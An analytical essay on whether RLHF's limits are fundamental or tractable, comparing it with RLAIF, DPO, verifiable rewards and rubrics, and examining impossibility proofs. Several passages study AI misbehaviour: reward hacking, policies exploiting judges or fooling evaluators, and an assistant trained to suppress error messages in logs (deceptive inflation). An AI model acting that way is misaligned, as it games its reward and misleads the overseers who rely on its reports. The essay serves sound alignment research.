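In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares outputs using written principles, and developers can train a reward model on its choices. Taken literally, the survey's definition of RLHF excludes this because humans don't make the evaluations. But Casper and colleagues argue that AI feedback "still fundamentally depends on humans", who produced the judging model's training data and control its prompts. If that dependence is enough to make RLAIF a form of RLHF, the expense of human annotation looks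 much less like a fundamental problem.

Segerie thought AI feedback might solve all four problems he attributed to human feedback: its cost, people's errors, the use of a reward model in place of people, and the difficulty of scaling up oversight. That seems too generous for the third problem, because in his own description developers still train a reward model, using an AI system's choices instead of people's. He also called the approach potentially better than RLHF because it needs no human feedback, which means it doesn't count as RLHF.

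Casper and colleagues have a better defence than the literal definition. They report three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 46% and 22% of the time. They add that AI feedback can't be a complete solution, because someone first has to make sure that the judging model is aligned. If they are right, AI feedback leaves the problem of human judgement unsolved whether or not it counts as RLHF, so this defence doesn't depend on a natural boundary around RLHF.

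**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** This method trains the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. It relies on the formula that Shlegeris used, rearranged to give the reward:

*r*(*x*) = β log( new probability of *x* / base probability of *x* ) + constant

The constant cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a score for each answer, so developers don't need to fit a separate reward model. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For example, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their scores grows by β log 4, or about 1.39β.

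By the survey's definition, DPO is therefore not RLHF, but a developer who switches to it keeps nearly all of RLHF's fundamental problems. She could claim to have escaped the problem of reward models that generalise badly, since she has none, but her policy still learns from a finite set of human choices and can generalise from them in the same wrong ways. Her evaluators can still prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and they still cost money.

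**Automatic checks.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. No one has to evaluate each output, and there is no model of human approval for the policy to exploit. This method is clearly outside the definition of RLHF, and it avoids several of the survey's fundamental problems on tasks that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers still have to choose what to reward and by how much, since they may also want a certain style or length.

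For open-ended tasks, developers can use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the results are combined into a single number. The judge's quality therefore matters a great deal, and according to *PaperGym* (2026), the policy can exploit the judge's blind spots. Reward hacking thus remains a problem when rubrics replace human approval, and counting rubrics as RLHF would not make that problem tractable.

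### Does a fixed definition answer the argument?

The obvious reply to the critic is that Casper and colleagues defined RLHF before they sorted its limitations. Conclusions that rest on a convention can still be factual. For instance, whether a runner can finish a marathon is a question of fact, even though the length of the race is a convention. Likewise, once "RLHF" has a fixed meaning, whether it can overcome a given problem is a question of fact. Broadening the term later to cover more methods doesn't refute the original answer.

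This reply counters the charge that the boundary of RLHF was moved to suit each case. It is less convincing for borderline methods, because the definition doesn't settle whether an AI judge can stand in for a human or whether filtering counts as optimisation. This uncertainty most affects the problems with human feedback, since most of these methods change that stage.

A fixed definition of RLHF can also produce labels that are correct but unhelpful. It would label as fundamental both a problem that developers could solve tomorrow by dropping the reward model and a problem that nobody knows how to solve. To follow the survey's advice, a developer needs to know how far outside RLHF to look.

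A defender could instead define RLHF by something that causes the failures. In their discussion, Casper and colleagues say that RLHF requires special caution because it optimises for human approval, so people will often struggle to notice its failures. If RLHF meant any training that optimises for human approval, it would include assisted evaluators, debate and DPO, but exclude automatic checks. AI feedback would count to the extent that the judging model copied human approval.

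Crossing this boundary changes what the policy learns to pursue, so the boundary is more than a convention. It gives the defender good grounds to reject the critic's second premise for tasks too difficult to evaluate and for misled evaluators. It doesn't help with the cost of feedback, which depends on who does the judging, or with poor generalisation, which any training on a finite sample can produce. The survey's boundary is also different, because its definition of RLHF excludes DPO.

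### What post-training consists of now

If the definition of RLHF is fixed, the labels "fundamental" and "tractable" apply to one particular kind of training, and developers have since added others. *PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant approach to post-training (the training that follows the first round on internet text) for reasoning. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based reinforcement learning as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

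*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* also proposes removing the judge. It gives the rubric to a copy of the model and trains the original, which isn't given the rubric, to match the copy's predictions word by word. The method uses no human evaluation of outputs, no reward model and no reward, so it has none of the survey's three parts.

These papers describe research trends and can't establish how a particular company trains its models. The companies' own documents disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It also reports improvements to "grading during reinforcement learning" and training against an automated attacker. Its training section doesn't specify whether people, reward models or automatic checks supply the grades.

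OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training data but not the rewards, so any of the data could have been part of RLHF or of something quite different. OpenAI used synthetic material from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and hired experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. It may also have used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings.

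The evidence of continuity is clearer at Anthropic, which still collects human choices and still uses preference data in reinforcement learning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. It also writes that it pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training material.

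That is close to the 2023 recipe, but the two descriptions don't establish whether the policy was trained through a reward model or directly on the preferences, whether AI systems supplied some of the preferences, or how large a part this training played. Opus 5's training may include RLHF in the survey's sense as one component among several. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's training don't establish even that much.

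A conclusion about 2023-style RLHF is therefore no longer a conclusion about a frontier model as a whole, though it can still apply to part of its training. If Anthropic's workers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the problems with human judgement described in the survey apply to whatever the model learns from that choice. They don't apply in the same way to what the same model learns from a mathematics problem marked by a program.

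## How the label depends on the alternatives and the systems in view

Other methods often share the problems that are called fundamental to RLHF, though a developer who reads that label may assume they avoid them. Casper and colleagues write in their closing discussion that some of RLHF's problems are "rather unique" to it, many are instances of broader problems in machine learning, and others belong to AI alignment in general. Their example of unique problems is the pair that arises from training the reward model and the policy together, and they label both tractable. Their example of a general alignment problem is deciding whose values to build into an AI system when people disagree. They label the corresponding RLHF problem, using one reward function for a diverse society, as fundamental.

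This is not contradictory, since one make of car may have a faulty door catch that a mechanic can fix in an hour, while tyres wear out on every car. But it complicates the survey's advice to avoid fundamental problems or compensate for them. Casper and colleagues write that none of the improved ways of combining preferences can align one system with groups whose views conflict. If no other method can either, giving up RLHF would not avoid the problem.

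No critic seems to have published this as an objection to the labels, so what follows is a reconstruction from the survey's own admissions.

### RLHF's limits compared with those of other methods

Someone who says that RLHF has a fundamental limitation could be making any of these claims:

- RLHF has the limitation, whatever may be true of other methods.
- RLHF has it worse than a particular alternative.
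- Every method has it.

The reasons in Appendix B mostly support the claim that RLHF has a given limitation. But a developer choosing between methods needs to know how RLHF compares with other methods, and the answer depends on which alternative she is considering. The table compares RLHF with one alternative for each of four problems that the survey calls fundamental.

| Problem | Alternative | How RLHF compares |
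|---|---|---|
| One reward function for a diverse society | Any other way of training one system for everyone | The same conflict remains, though majority rule can make it worse |
| Policies that fail in deployment despite correct rewards | Training on expert demonstrations | Much the same, since both learn from a finite sample |
| Humans whom a model can mislead | Rewards from automatic checks | Worse, on tasks that a program can check |
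| Reward hacking | A reward function written by hand | Better, by the survey's own account |

The conflict of values extends beyond RLHF. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses reasonable moral disagreement as a problem for crowdsourcing before turning to RLHF as one of two approaches that aim to improve on crowdsourcing. Standard RLHF adds its own difficulty by making the majority's choices the reward. Casper and colleagues list methods that reduce the majority's dominance, such as modelling evaluators separately or tuning a model to each user. These methods help when two people want different things from their own chatbots, but not when two groups disagree about whether a moderation system should delete a post, because the post either stays up or comes down.

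Failure in deployment is also widespread. A policy can learn the wrong goal from perfect rewards if the right goal always coincided with something else during training. For example, if a delivery robot's depot always had a red door during training, the robot may learn to head for red doors. A robot trained to copy an expert driver could pick up the same habit.

RLHF compares poorly with the alternatives when people can be misled and a program can check the answer instead. Training on demonstrations also avoids this problem, since a model that copies an expert's answers gets no reward for fooling an evaluator. But Casper and colleagues point out that demonstrations take more effort and expertise to collect, and that their quality depends on the demonstrator's talent.

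Reward hacking is the most awkward case for the label, because Casper and colleagues list some protection against it among RLHF's advantages. RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards. For example, if a hand-written rule gives a cleaning robot a point for each piece of rubbish it collects, the robot could earn more points by tipping over bins. A person watching the robot would mark this down.

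Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a goal that would lead to good results if a system pursued it. A commenter on the forum question *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?* argued that RLHF leaves almost entirely undefined what the reward should be, and that in practice companies pay online workers to think about a task for a few seconds. The commenter saw no "principled distinction" between RLHF and other standard reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues' claim is compatible with this, since human feedback could produce less hacking than a hand-written rule without being a different kind of solution. But if the commenter is right, a developer can't escape reward hacking by changing the source of the reward and has to give up reinforcement learning.

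Most of these comparisons rest on argument, but *Aligning to What?* reports measurements, using a model without preference training as the baseline. The researchers applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, and tested the results for bias against African Americans. They asked about race directly and also used matched-guise probing, which tests whether a model judges speakers differently by their dialect. In most cases, training worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same as in the base model.

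This is limited evidence about RLHF because it concerns one small model, and the survey's definition of RLHF excludes two of the three methods, DPO and ORPO. But a developer needs the comparison with the base model, and the survey's labels don't provide that comparison. Casper and colleagues call biased evaluators and biased base models tractable problems, yet a model may be no less biased after preference training than before it. RLHF may also be a better choice than a hand-written reward, even though they call reward hacking a fundamental problem.

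### Why a shared limitation still matters

A defender of the survey can reply that a limitation matters to anyone who relies on a method, even if every other method has it too. A driver needs to know how much weight a bridge can bear, even if every other bridge is equally weak. Casper and colleagues wrote for people who were already releasing models trained with RLHF, so a list of what RLHF can't do was useful to them whatever the alternatives were.

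This reply is a good defence of listing shared limitations, and it also changes the advice that should come with them. If all training methods share a limitation, developers can still compensate for it and keep the system away from tasks where the limitation would do serious harm. A hospital that can't find a safe way to train a diagnostic model can leave diagnosis to its doctors. "Not using RLHF" is then useful advice, provided it means not using a trained model for the task at all.

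Compensating is harder when the safeguards share the limitation, as the survey warned. For a model and a reviewer who checks its answers:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the model failed)

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1 in 100 conversations, and reviewers miss 1 in 10 harmful answers. If these failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through in 1 in 1,000 conversations. But the chatbot's harmful answers may be the ones that fooled evaluators during training. If they fool the reviewers too, review stops none of them and the rate stays at 1 in 100.

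### The same label for very different systems

Whether RLHF can cope with a problem also depends on what the trained system can do. "Humans cannot evaluate difficult tasks well" applies both to people who check a chatbot's summaries and to people who oversee a system that outperforms them, but the consequences differ. In the main text, Casper and colleagues support the label "fundamental" partly with evidence about ordinary models, including the summary-checking experiment by Saunders and co-workers. In Appendix B, their reason is that people can't be expected to properly evaluate superhuman models on complex tasks.

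In the summary experiment, somebody must have known about the errors, because the ones that evaluators missed were counted. A developer could hire more expert evaluators and measure how many more errors they caught, so the problem looks tractable for that kind of model. If a system outperforms every available expert, the developer has no better evaluators to hire and no reliable count of missed errors.

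The same gap can exist between a modest system and an inexperienced evaluator. Bowman and colleagues, whom the survey cites, used tasks on which non-experts struggled to grade answers, and argued that human feedback alone wouldn't be enough to oversee superhuman AI. A developer could replace those non-experts with experts, but would have nobody better to replace the experts who oversee a superhuman system.

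Even then, people may be able to judge a system they can't match. A beginner can't assess a chess program's twentieth move but can see that the program won the game. Human feedback could still work where results come quickly and anyone can recognise them. It is much less promising where results take years to appear, or where the system can make a bad result look like a good one. The label would therefore be more informative if it included both the system and the task.

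The entry on power-seeking has a similar problem. The survey's question-answering model, which steers people away from awkward subjects, may annoy them or leave them misinformed. A system with access to money or other computers could do far more damage by pursuing influence, yet both get the same label. Greater capability can also make a problem easier to solve, as Segerie thought might happen with mode collapse.

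### Disagreements about AI risk

People can also agree about a system's abilities but disagree about which of its failures matter. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF seems to improve average behaviour, but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear. Suppose RLHF cuts a chatbot's rude or careless answers from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, but a rare prompt can still get it to help someone build a weapon. Someone who worries about everyday harm would see great progress, while someone worried about a single catastrophe would see almost none.

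The forum post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* shows how much can depend on a view of risk. Its writer argues as follows:

1. AI makes conflict cheaper for criminals and other small groups, so unrestricted conflict between AI systems is almost certain.
2. Such a conflict will force the systems to pursue some goal by any means.
3. Nobody has found a goal that would be safe for a system to pursue in that way.

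The writer then judges RLHF by whether it would help in such a conflict. People couldn't give feedback fast enough, and they couldn't tell whether an attack on an enemy system would also hurt bystanders. The winning side might not have used RLHF responsibly in the first place.

One commenter replied that the writer was "assessing RLHF using your model of AI risk". The commenter suggested that the disagreement might have nothing to do with RLHF and might disappear if the writer and RLHF's inventors agreed about the risk. The commenter doubted that the inventors had meant RLHF to give AI systems the right values, but thought it might still be useful for getting helpful behaviour from models, as long as their abilities and capacity for deception didn't increase suddenly. The replies also included an objection to the scenario itself, which was that when one party seeks domination by any means,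 the others can join forces against it.

The commenter's diagnosis fits the argument about conflict. A war too fast for human judgement would defeat any method that depends on it, and one reply noted that cheaper conflict isn't an argument against RLHF specifically. The diagnosis fits the rest of the post less well. The writer also complains that RLHF conceals problems that researchers could otherwise study, because it trains models to take actions that look good to people. Two people with the same view of AI risk could disagree about whether RLHF conceals problems, and they could test it by looking for failures that evaluators missed.

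The commenter's point applies to the survey's labels, though the post isn't about them, because a limitation matters only in relation to what people expect of the method. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF is both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical way of aligning deployed systems, and that they assess it as the latter. A researcher who values RLHF as a first step towards better methods could therefore accept every label in the survey. She might have to defend the claim that people use it as a first step, though. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the survey's presenters complain that RLHF's effects on what AI systems can do have become more prominent than its effects on safety.

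### Training and the world around it

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their survey focuses on technical challenges. Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* had similarly looked for technical gaps and set aside the effects of RLHF research on the world. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object that the survey's challenges concern only the training of models and leave out how people interact with them afterwards. They report the survey's division into fundamental and tractable problems without disputing where any problem belongs. Their argument still gives a critic another reason to doubt the division, because a problem that looks solved during training may return when people use the model.

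Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues draw on system safety, a field that studies accidents in systems controlled by software. Its central assumption is that engineers can't make a system safe through the design of a model or algorithm alone. They also have to consider where people will use it, whom it will affect, and which institutions will govern it. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, wrote of a "curse of flexibility": people can make software do much more than they can make it do safely, and it can become so complex that nobody understands what it should do. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think this is a particular danger for language models because developers now build them for general use.

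Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give sycophancy as one example. Agreeing with a user helps in some contexts and does harm in others. A novelist may want a chatbot to adopt her narrator's opinions, but a patient who has misdiagnosed himself needs it to disagree. The researchers argue that a general-purpose system is unlikely to tell such cases apart reliably, however much RLHF it undergoes. They recommend smaller models with limited purposes, because engineers can specify what these models should do and check that they do it. If they are right, sycophancy could be tractable in a tool that only answers medical questions and fundamental in a general-purpose chatbot.

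They also criticise having evaluators judge harm from isolated examples, far from any real setting. They welcome reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators the later outcomes of an interaction before they give feedback. For example, an evaluator might like a salesman's answer until she learns that the product doesn't do what he promised. This method still uses evaluators' judgement. If developers fit a reward model to that judgement, the method is RLHF by the survey's definition, so part of the sociotechnical critique is a call for better RLHF.

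Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues moderated their critique between the preprint and the journal version. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), the preprint, called value alignment "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". They argued that human values and situations vary too much for any set of techniques to suit them all, and that no training dataset could cover every context in which safety matters. In the journal version, they call value alignment "misconceived if seen and addressed through a mostly technical point of view", and add that work on RLHF can inform, and be informed by, the design of institutions and decision-making processes. The new wording leaves room for RLHF to do part of the task, which "impossible" would put entirely beyond any training method.

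Neither version gives a developer much reason to choose another training method over RLHF. In the journal version, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues extend the critique to AI feedback and DPO because, they argue, there is no single set of detailed and uncontroversial values to align a model to. This objection applies to every training method, and they support it with conceptual argument and earlier research rather than experiments of their own.

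The critique most weakens some of the labels that sound most reassuring, such as the tractable label for finding representative evaluators, which relies on better selection and training. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that even workers from many countries have an incentive to give the ratings they think their mostly Western employers want. Hiring a more varied group wouldn't remove that incentive, and someone would still have to decide whom the evaluators should represent. The critique doesn't affect other labels. For example, evaluators who see the robotic hand from a second angle can tell whether it has actually grasped the ball, whatever institution employs them.

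Both groups agree that better training won't be enough. Casper and colleagues ask for audits and disclosure, and criticise OpenAI for paying Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for distressing work. They also say that progress will require confronting the question of who controls an approach to alignment, citing an earlier paper by Roel Dobbe, who later co-wrote the sociotechnical critique. In the preprint, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that the survey made similar suggestions.

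They differ over what a list of RLHF's problems should include, and this affects how a developer should read the word "fundamental". A fundamental problem calls for a method other than RLHF, but that method need not be another way of training a model. For the problem of a diverse society, it might be a public consultation on how a government chatbot should answer disputed questions, with a way for people to appeal. The consultation wouldn't make the public agree, but it would give people a say in the decision even if their view lost, which a new training algorithm can't do by itself.

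## Whether impossibility proofs settle which limits are fundamental

The strongest reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that some of RLHF's limits have been proved mathematically. People can reasonably disagree about how many mistakes are acceptable or whether AI feedback counts as RLHF, but not about whether a valid proof holds. Casper and colleagues rely on two such proofs in their entry on reward hacking. One shows that it is rarely safe to optimise an imperfect measure of success, and the other shows that, under mild conditions, developers should expect reward hacking by default.

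An impossibility result shows that, under certain assumptions, no method of a given kind can reach a particular goal. It justifies the label "fundamental" only if its assumptions hold for every form of RLHF and developers need to reach that goal. If developers can drop an assumption and still be doing RLHF, that change counts as better methodology under the survey's definition. Four papers published between 2022 and 2025 present impossibility results, and none of the results meets both conditions, although developers can avoid some of them only in ways that require substantial resources.

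### An error that more data won't fix

The survey's example of lost information works like a small impossibility proof. An evaluator always values action A at 1. She values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when she overlooks what it achieved, so she prefers A in 60% of comparisons.

Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring one option depends only on the gap between the two scores:

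P(A preferred to B) = exp( *r*(A) ) / [ exp( *r*(A) ) + exp( *r*(B) ) ]

If A wins 60% of the time, the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B) must be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A million more comparisons would only measure that gap more precisely. Ratings lead to the opposite conclusion:

| Feedback | Result for A | Result for B | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | Wins 60% | Wins 40% | A is better, by 0.41 |
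| Ratings | Average of 1 | Average of 4 | B is better, by 3 |

Optimisation then magnifies the error. If the base model produces A and B equally often and the penalty for moving away from it is weak (β = 0.1), the trained policy will produce A about 58 times as often as B.

The mistake arises because the Bradley–Terry model takes the 60% to mean that the evaluator slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses at random, when in fact she strongly prefers B whenever she notices its value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that if evaluators do see everything and choose as the model assumes, enough comparisons reveal the value of every outcome up to a constant, which is all a developer needs to find the best policy.

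A developer who asks for ratings instead of pairwise choices removes the error while still using RLHF. The example is a proof about pairwise choices and doesn't apply to the other kinds of feedback that RLHF can use.

Casper and colleagues report that people often don't know what number to give an answer, and that the order of the examples affects their ratings. An average rating of 4 ranks B correctly, but undervalues it if B is really worth 10 every time. In one study they cite, evaluators used a slider to show how strongly they preferred an option, but this required a more complicated model of each evaluator. So although richer feedback fixes the error in the example, the survey's claim that it takes more effort still holds.

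### Two definitions of a safe reward

The best-known proof in the survey's entry on reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the reward that people really care about. A reward model is one example. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

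*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy while making the true result worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

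That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0.4, but the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1.4 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If developers consider a continuous range of policies that can vary in every direction (an open set), an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank them all exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase in exactly the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that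 score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range.

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. For those, Skalse and colleagues proved a second theorem, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. With exactly two policies, a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it, so it cannot be both different from the true reward and unhackable. The corrected version requires policies whose behaviour varies in more than one direction. The paper also extends the first theorem to world models, which are learned simulations of an environment, but finds no equivalent of the second.

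The second theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a reward model trained on people's choices may not be that proxy. Casper and colleagues summarise the research by writing that unhackable proxies are "very rare in complex environments". The distinction in the theorems is instead between continuous ranges of policies and finite lists of them.

More importantly, a proxy can be hackable without being hacked. The first theorem proves that a harmful step exists among the possible policies, but training may never take it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses of true reward or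 estimate how likely training is to reach a bad policy. They also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. Only measurements on deployed models can test that claim.

Their practical conclusion doesn't match the survey's label of "fundamental". They write that developers must restrict the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or stop optimising reward functions altogether. Only the last means giving up RLHF. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model already limits optimisation, and developers can also stop training early.

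*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the policy that training starts from, and hacking occurs only if the trained policy ends up with less true reward than that starting policy. Suppose training raises a chatbot's true quality from 50 to 70, and further training lowers it to 65 while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues would call this proxy hackable because the further training lowered true quality, but under the weaker definition no hacking has occurred because 65 is still better than 50.

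The choice between these definitions can reverse the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out hacking in the weaker sense when its conditions hold. The theorem shows how to get a safe proxy without contradicting the proof that safe proxies are unavailable, because the two use different definitions. Neither proof can decide whether a developer needs training that never makes anything worse or training that leaves the model better than it was, which is the same choice of standard that the survey left open.

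Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether language models must hallucinate, or invent false statements. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the correct answers. It proves that no language model can learn all such functions, so every model must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), this result holds whatever the model's design, training data or prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and co-workers, makes OpenAI's case that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. Both sides can be right because they mean different things by hallucination. A model that always answered "I don't know" would invent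 nothing, but it would hallucinate constantly by the first definition, because its output wouldn't match the correct answers. Another paper states a third position in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

### Dropping an assumption within RLHF

The survey's entry on diverse societies seems better suited to a proof, because Casper and colleagues call its label "trivial". *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides one. The proof assumes that the population contains groups with different preferences, and that developers pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward model to them.

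With enough data, that reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many choices each group supplied. Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the choices and prefers a long answer to a short one 90% of the time, while a minority supplies 20% and prefers the long answer only 10% of the time. The pooled figure is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

This is 16 points away from the majority's preference and 64 points away from the minority's. With two groups, each group's error is the difference between their preferences (80 points here) multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

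Chakraborty and colleagues follow this error through to the trained policy. They define a group's "alignment gap" as how much better the group would do, by its own reward, if developers trained a policy for that group alone. Their theorem puts a floor under the gap:

Gap ≥ *C* × ε × (1 − η)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, η is the group's share of the data, and *C* is a positive number that depends on the model and the training. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has the highest floor, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't lower it.

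Dropping the assumption of a single reward model avoids the impossibility result. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then refit each model to its own group, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. When they train the policy, they find the group currently doing worst and adjust the policy in its favour. This "max-min" rule aims to make the lowest group's result as high as possible.

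Casper and colleagues cite another, older proof, by Zhao and co-workers, that binary choices can't identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context. This proof doesn't rule out the new method, which has additional context because it records who made each choice. The proof would apply if a developer discarded that record.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. The researchers simulated the preferences of an 80% majority that liked positive reviews and a 20% minority that liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

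They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the evaluators. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices as they changed the balance of the data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

With two choices, guessing is right half the time, so a two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority. A model trained with the max-min method beat the untrained Tulu model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on ten-to-one data beat it 55% and 45% of the time. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

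In the top row of the table, where the groups were equal in size, one reward model served both about equally well. This suggests that a developer who knows which groups exist could reduce the harm by balancing her data, which is simpler than adding a second reward model.

The max-min method is still RLHF by the survey's definition. The theorem therefore supports the survey's heading, that a *single* reward function can't represent a diverse society, but not the label "fundamental", which requires that no form of RLHF can overcome the problem.

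But a defender of the label can point out that the escape is only partial. The film reviews were an easy case, because a review can be both positive and short. If one group wants long answers and the other wants short ones, a single policy for everyone must leave at least one group worse off than a policy of its own would. The alignment gap then stays above zero for the max-min method too, although the method changes who bears it.

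### One theorem behind two labels

Proofs do not determine which problems the survey labels fundamental. Some of the most detailed proofs about RLHF concern evaluators who see only part of the situation, a problem the survey calls tractable.

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who observes some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the outcome that she believes is better. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore trains the policy to maximise how good its results look to her. The researchers separate two kinds of error: overestimation, when a result looks better than it is, and underestimation, when it looks worse. On average,

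apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while RLHF selects a policy that is worth 6 but looks worth 9. The left side of the equation is −2 for the best policy and +3 for the selected one. This rise of 5 requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Their first theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Under that assumption, if the policy that RLHF favours is not truly the best, it must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better than the best one partly by increasing the evaluator's overestimation. Overjustification means that it reduces underestimation at the expense of the real task. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave childhood examples of both to Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems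 with Scott Emmons*. Told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch (deceptive inflation) or keep carrying the broom past his parents while they were trying to watch television (overjustification).

In the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if a package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If she rarely suspects hiding, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, RLHF trains it to fill the log with detail she doesn't want to read.

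This theorem describes what goes wrong if RLHF selects the wrong policy, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Lang and colleagues' second theorem is closer to a true impossibility result. Even if developers know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and have unlimited comparisons, they can recover the values behind her choices only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", meaning any changes in value that cancel out in her beliefs.

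For example, suppose an evaluator sees only the log, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, and values the honest installation at 6 and the other at 2. Her choices depend only on the average, 4. A reward model that gave 2 to the honest installation and 6 to the other would predict every choice equally well, but would teach the assistant to suppress errors. Without some further assumption, no learning algorithm can determine which reward model is right.

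Lang and colleagues tested whether it helps to model what the evaluator can see, using a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software task. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. RLHF that accounted for what the evaluator could see found it in three, although the researchers attributed one success to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the evaluator's values.

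The survey's remedy, showing evaluators everything the policy observes, removes the assumption behind both theorems, but the survey says that presenting everything comprehensibly could be a challenge. Lang and colleagues expect evaluators to see less by default as assistants do more of their work in the background with software tools and web pages. They suggest combining a few full views, which take more resources to provide, with many partial ones that take fewer, or letting evaluators question the model about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers are truthful.

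Emmons said in his interview with Filan that he studied evaluators with a limited view, the subject of the theorems, partly because they resemble evaluators with limited reasoning. For example, a chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect sees facts about the game that the opponent can't. He added that the paper doesn't make this idea precise.

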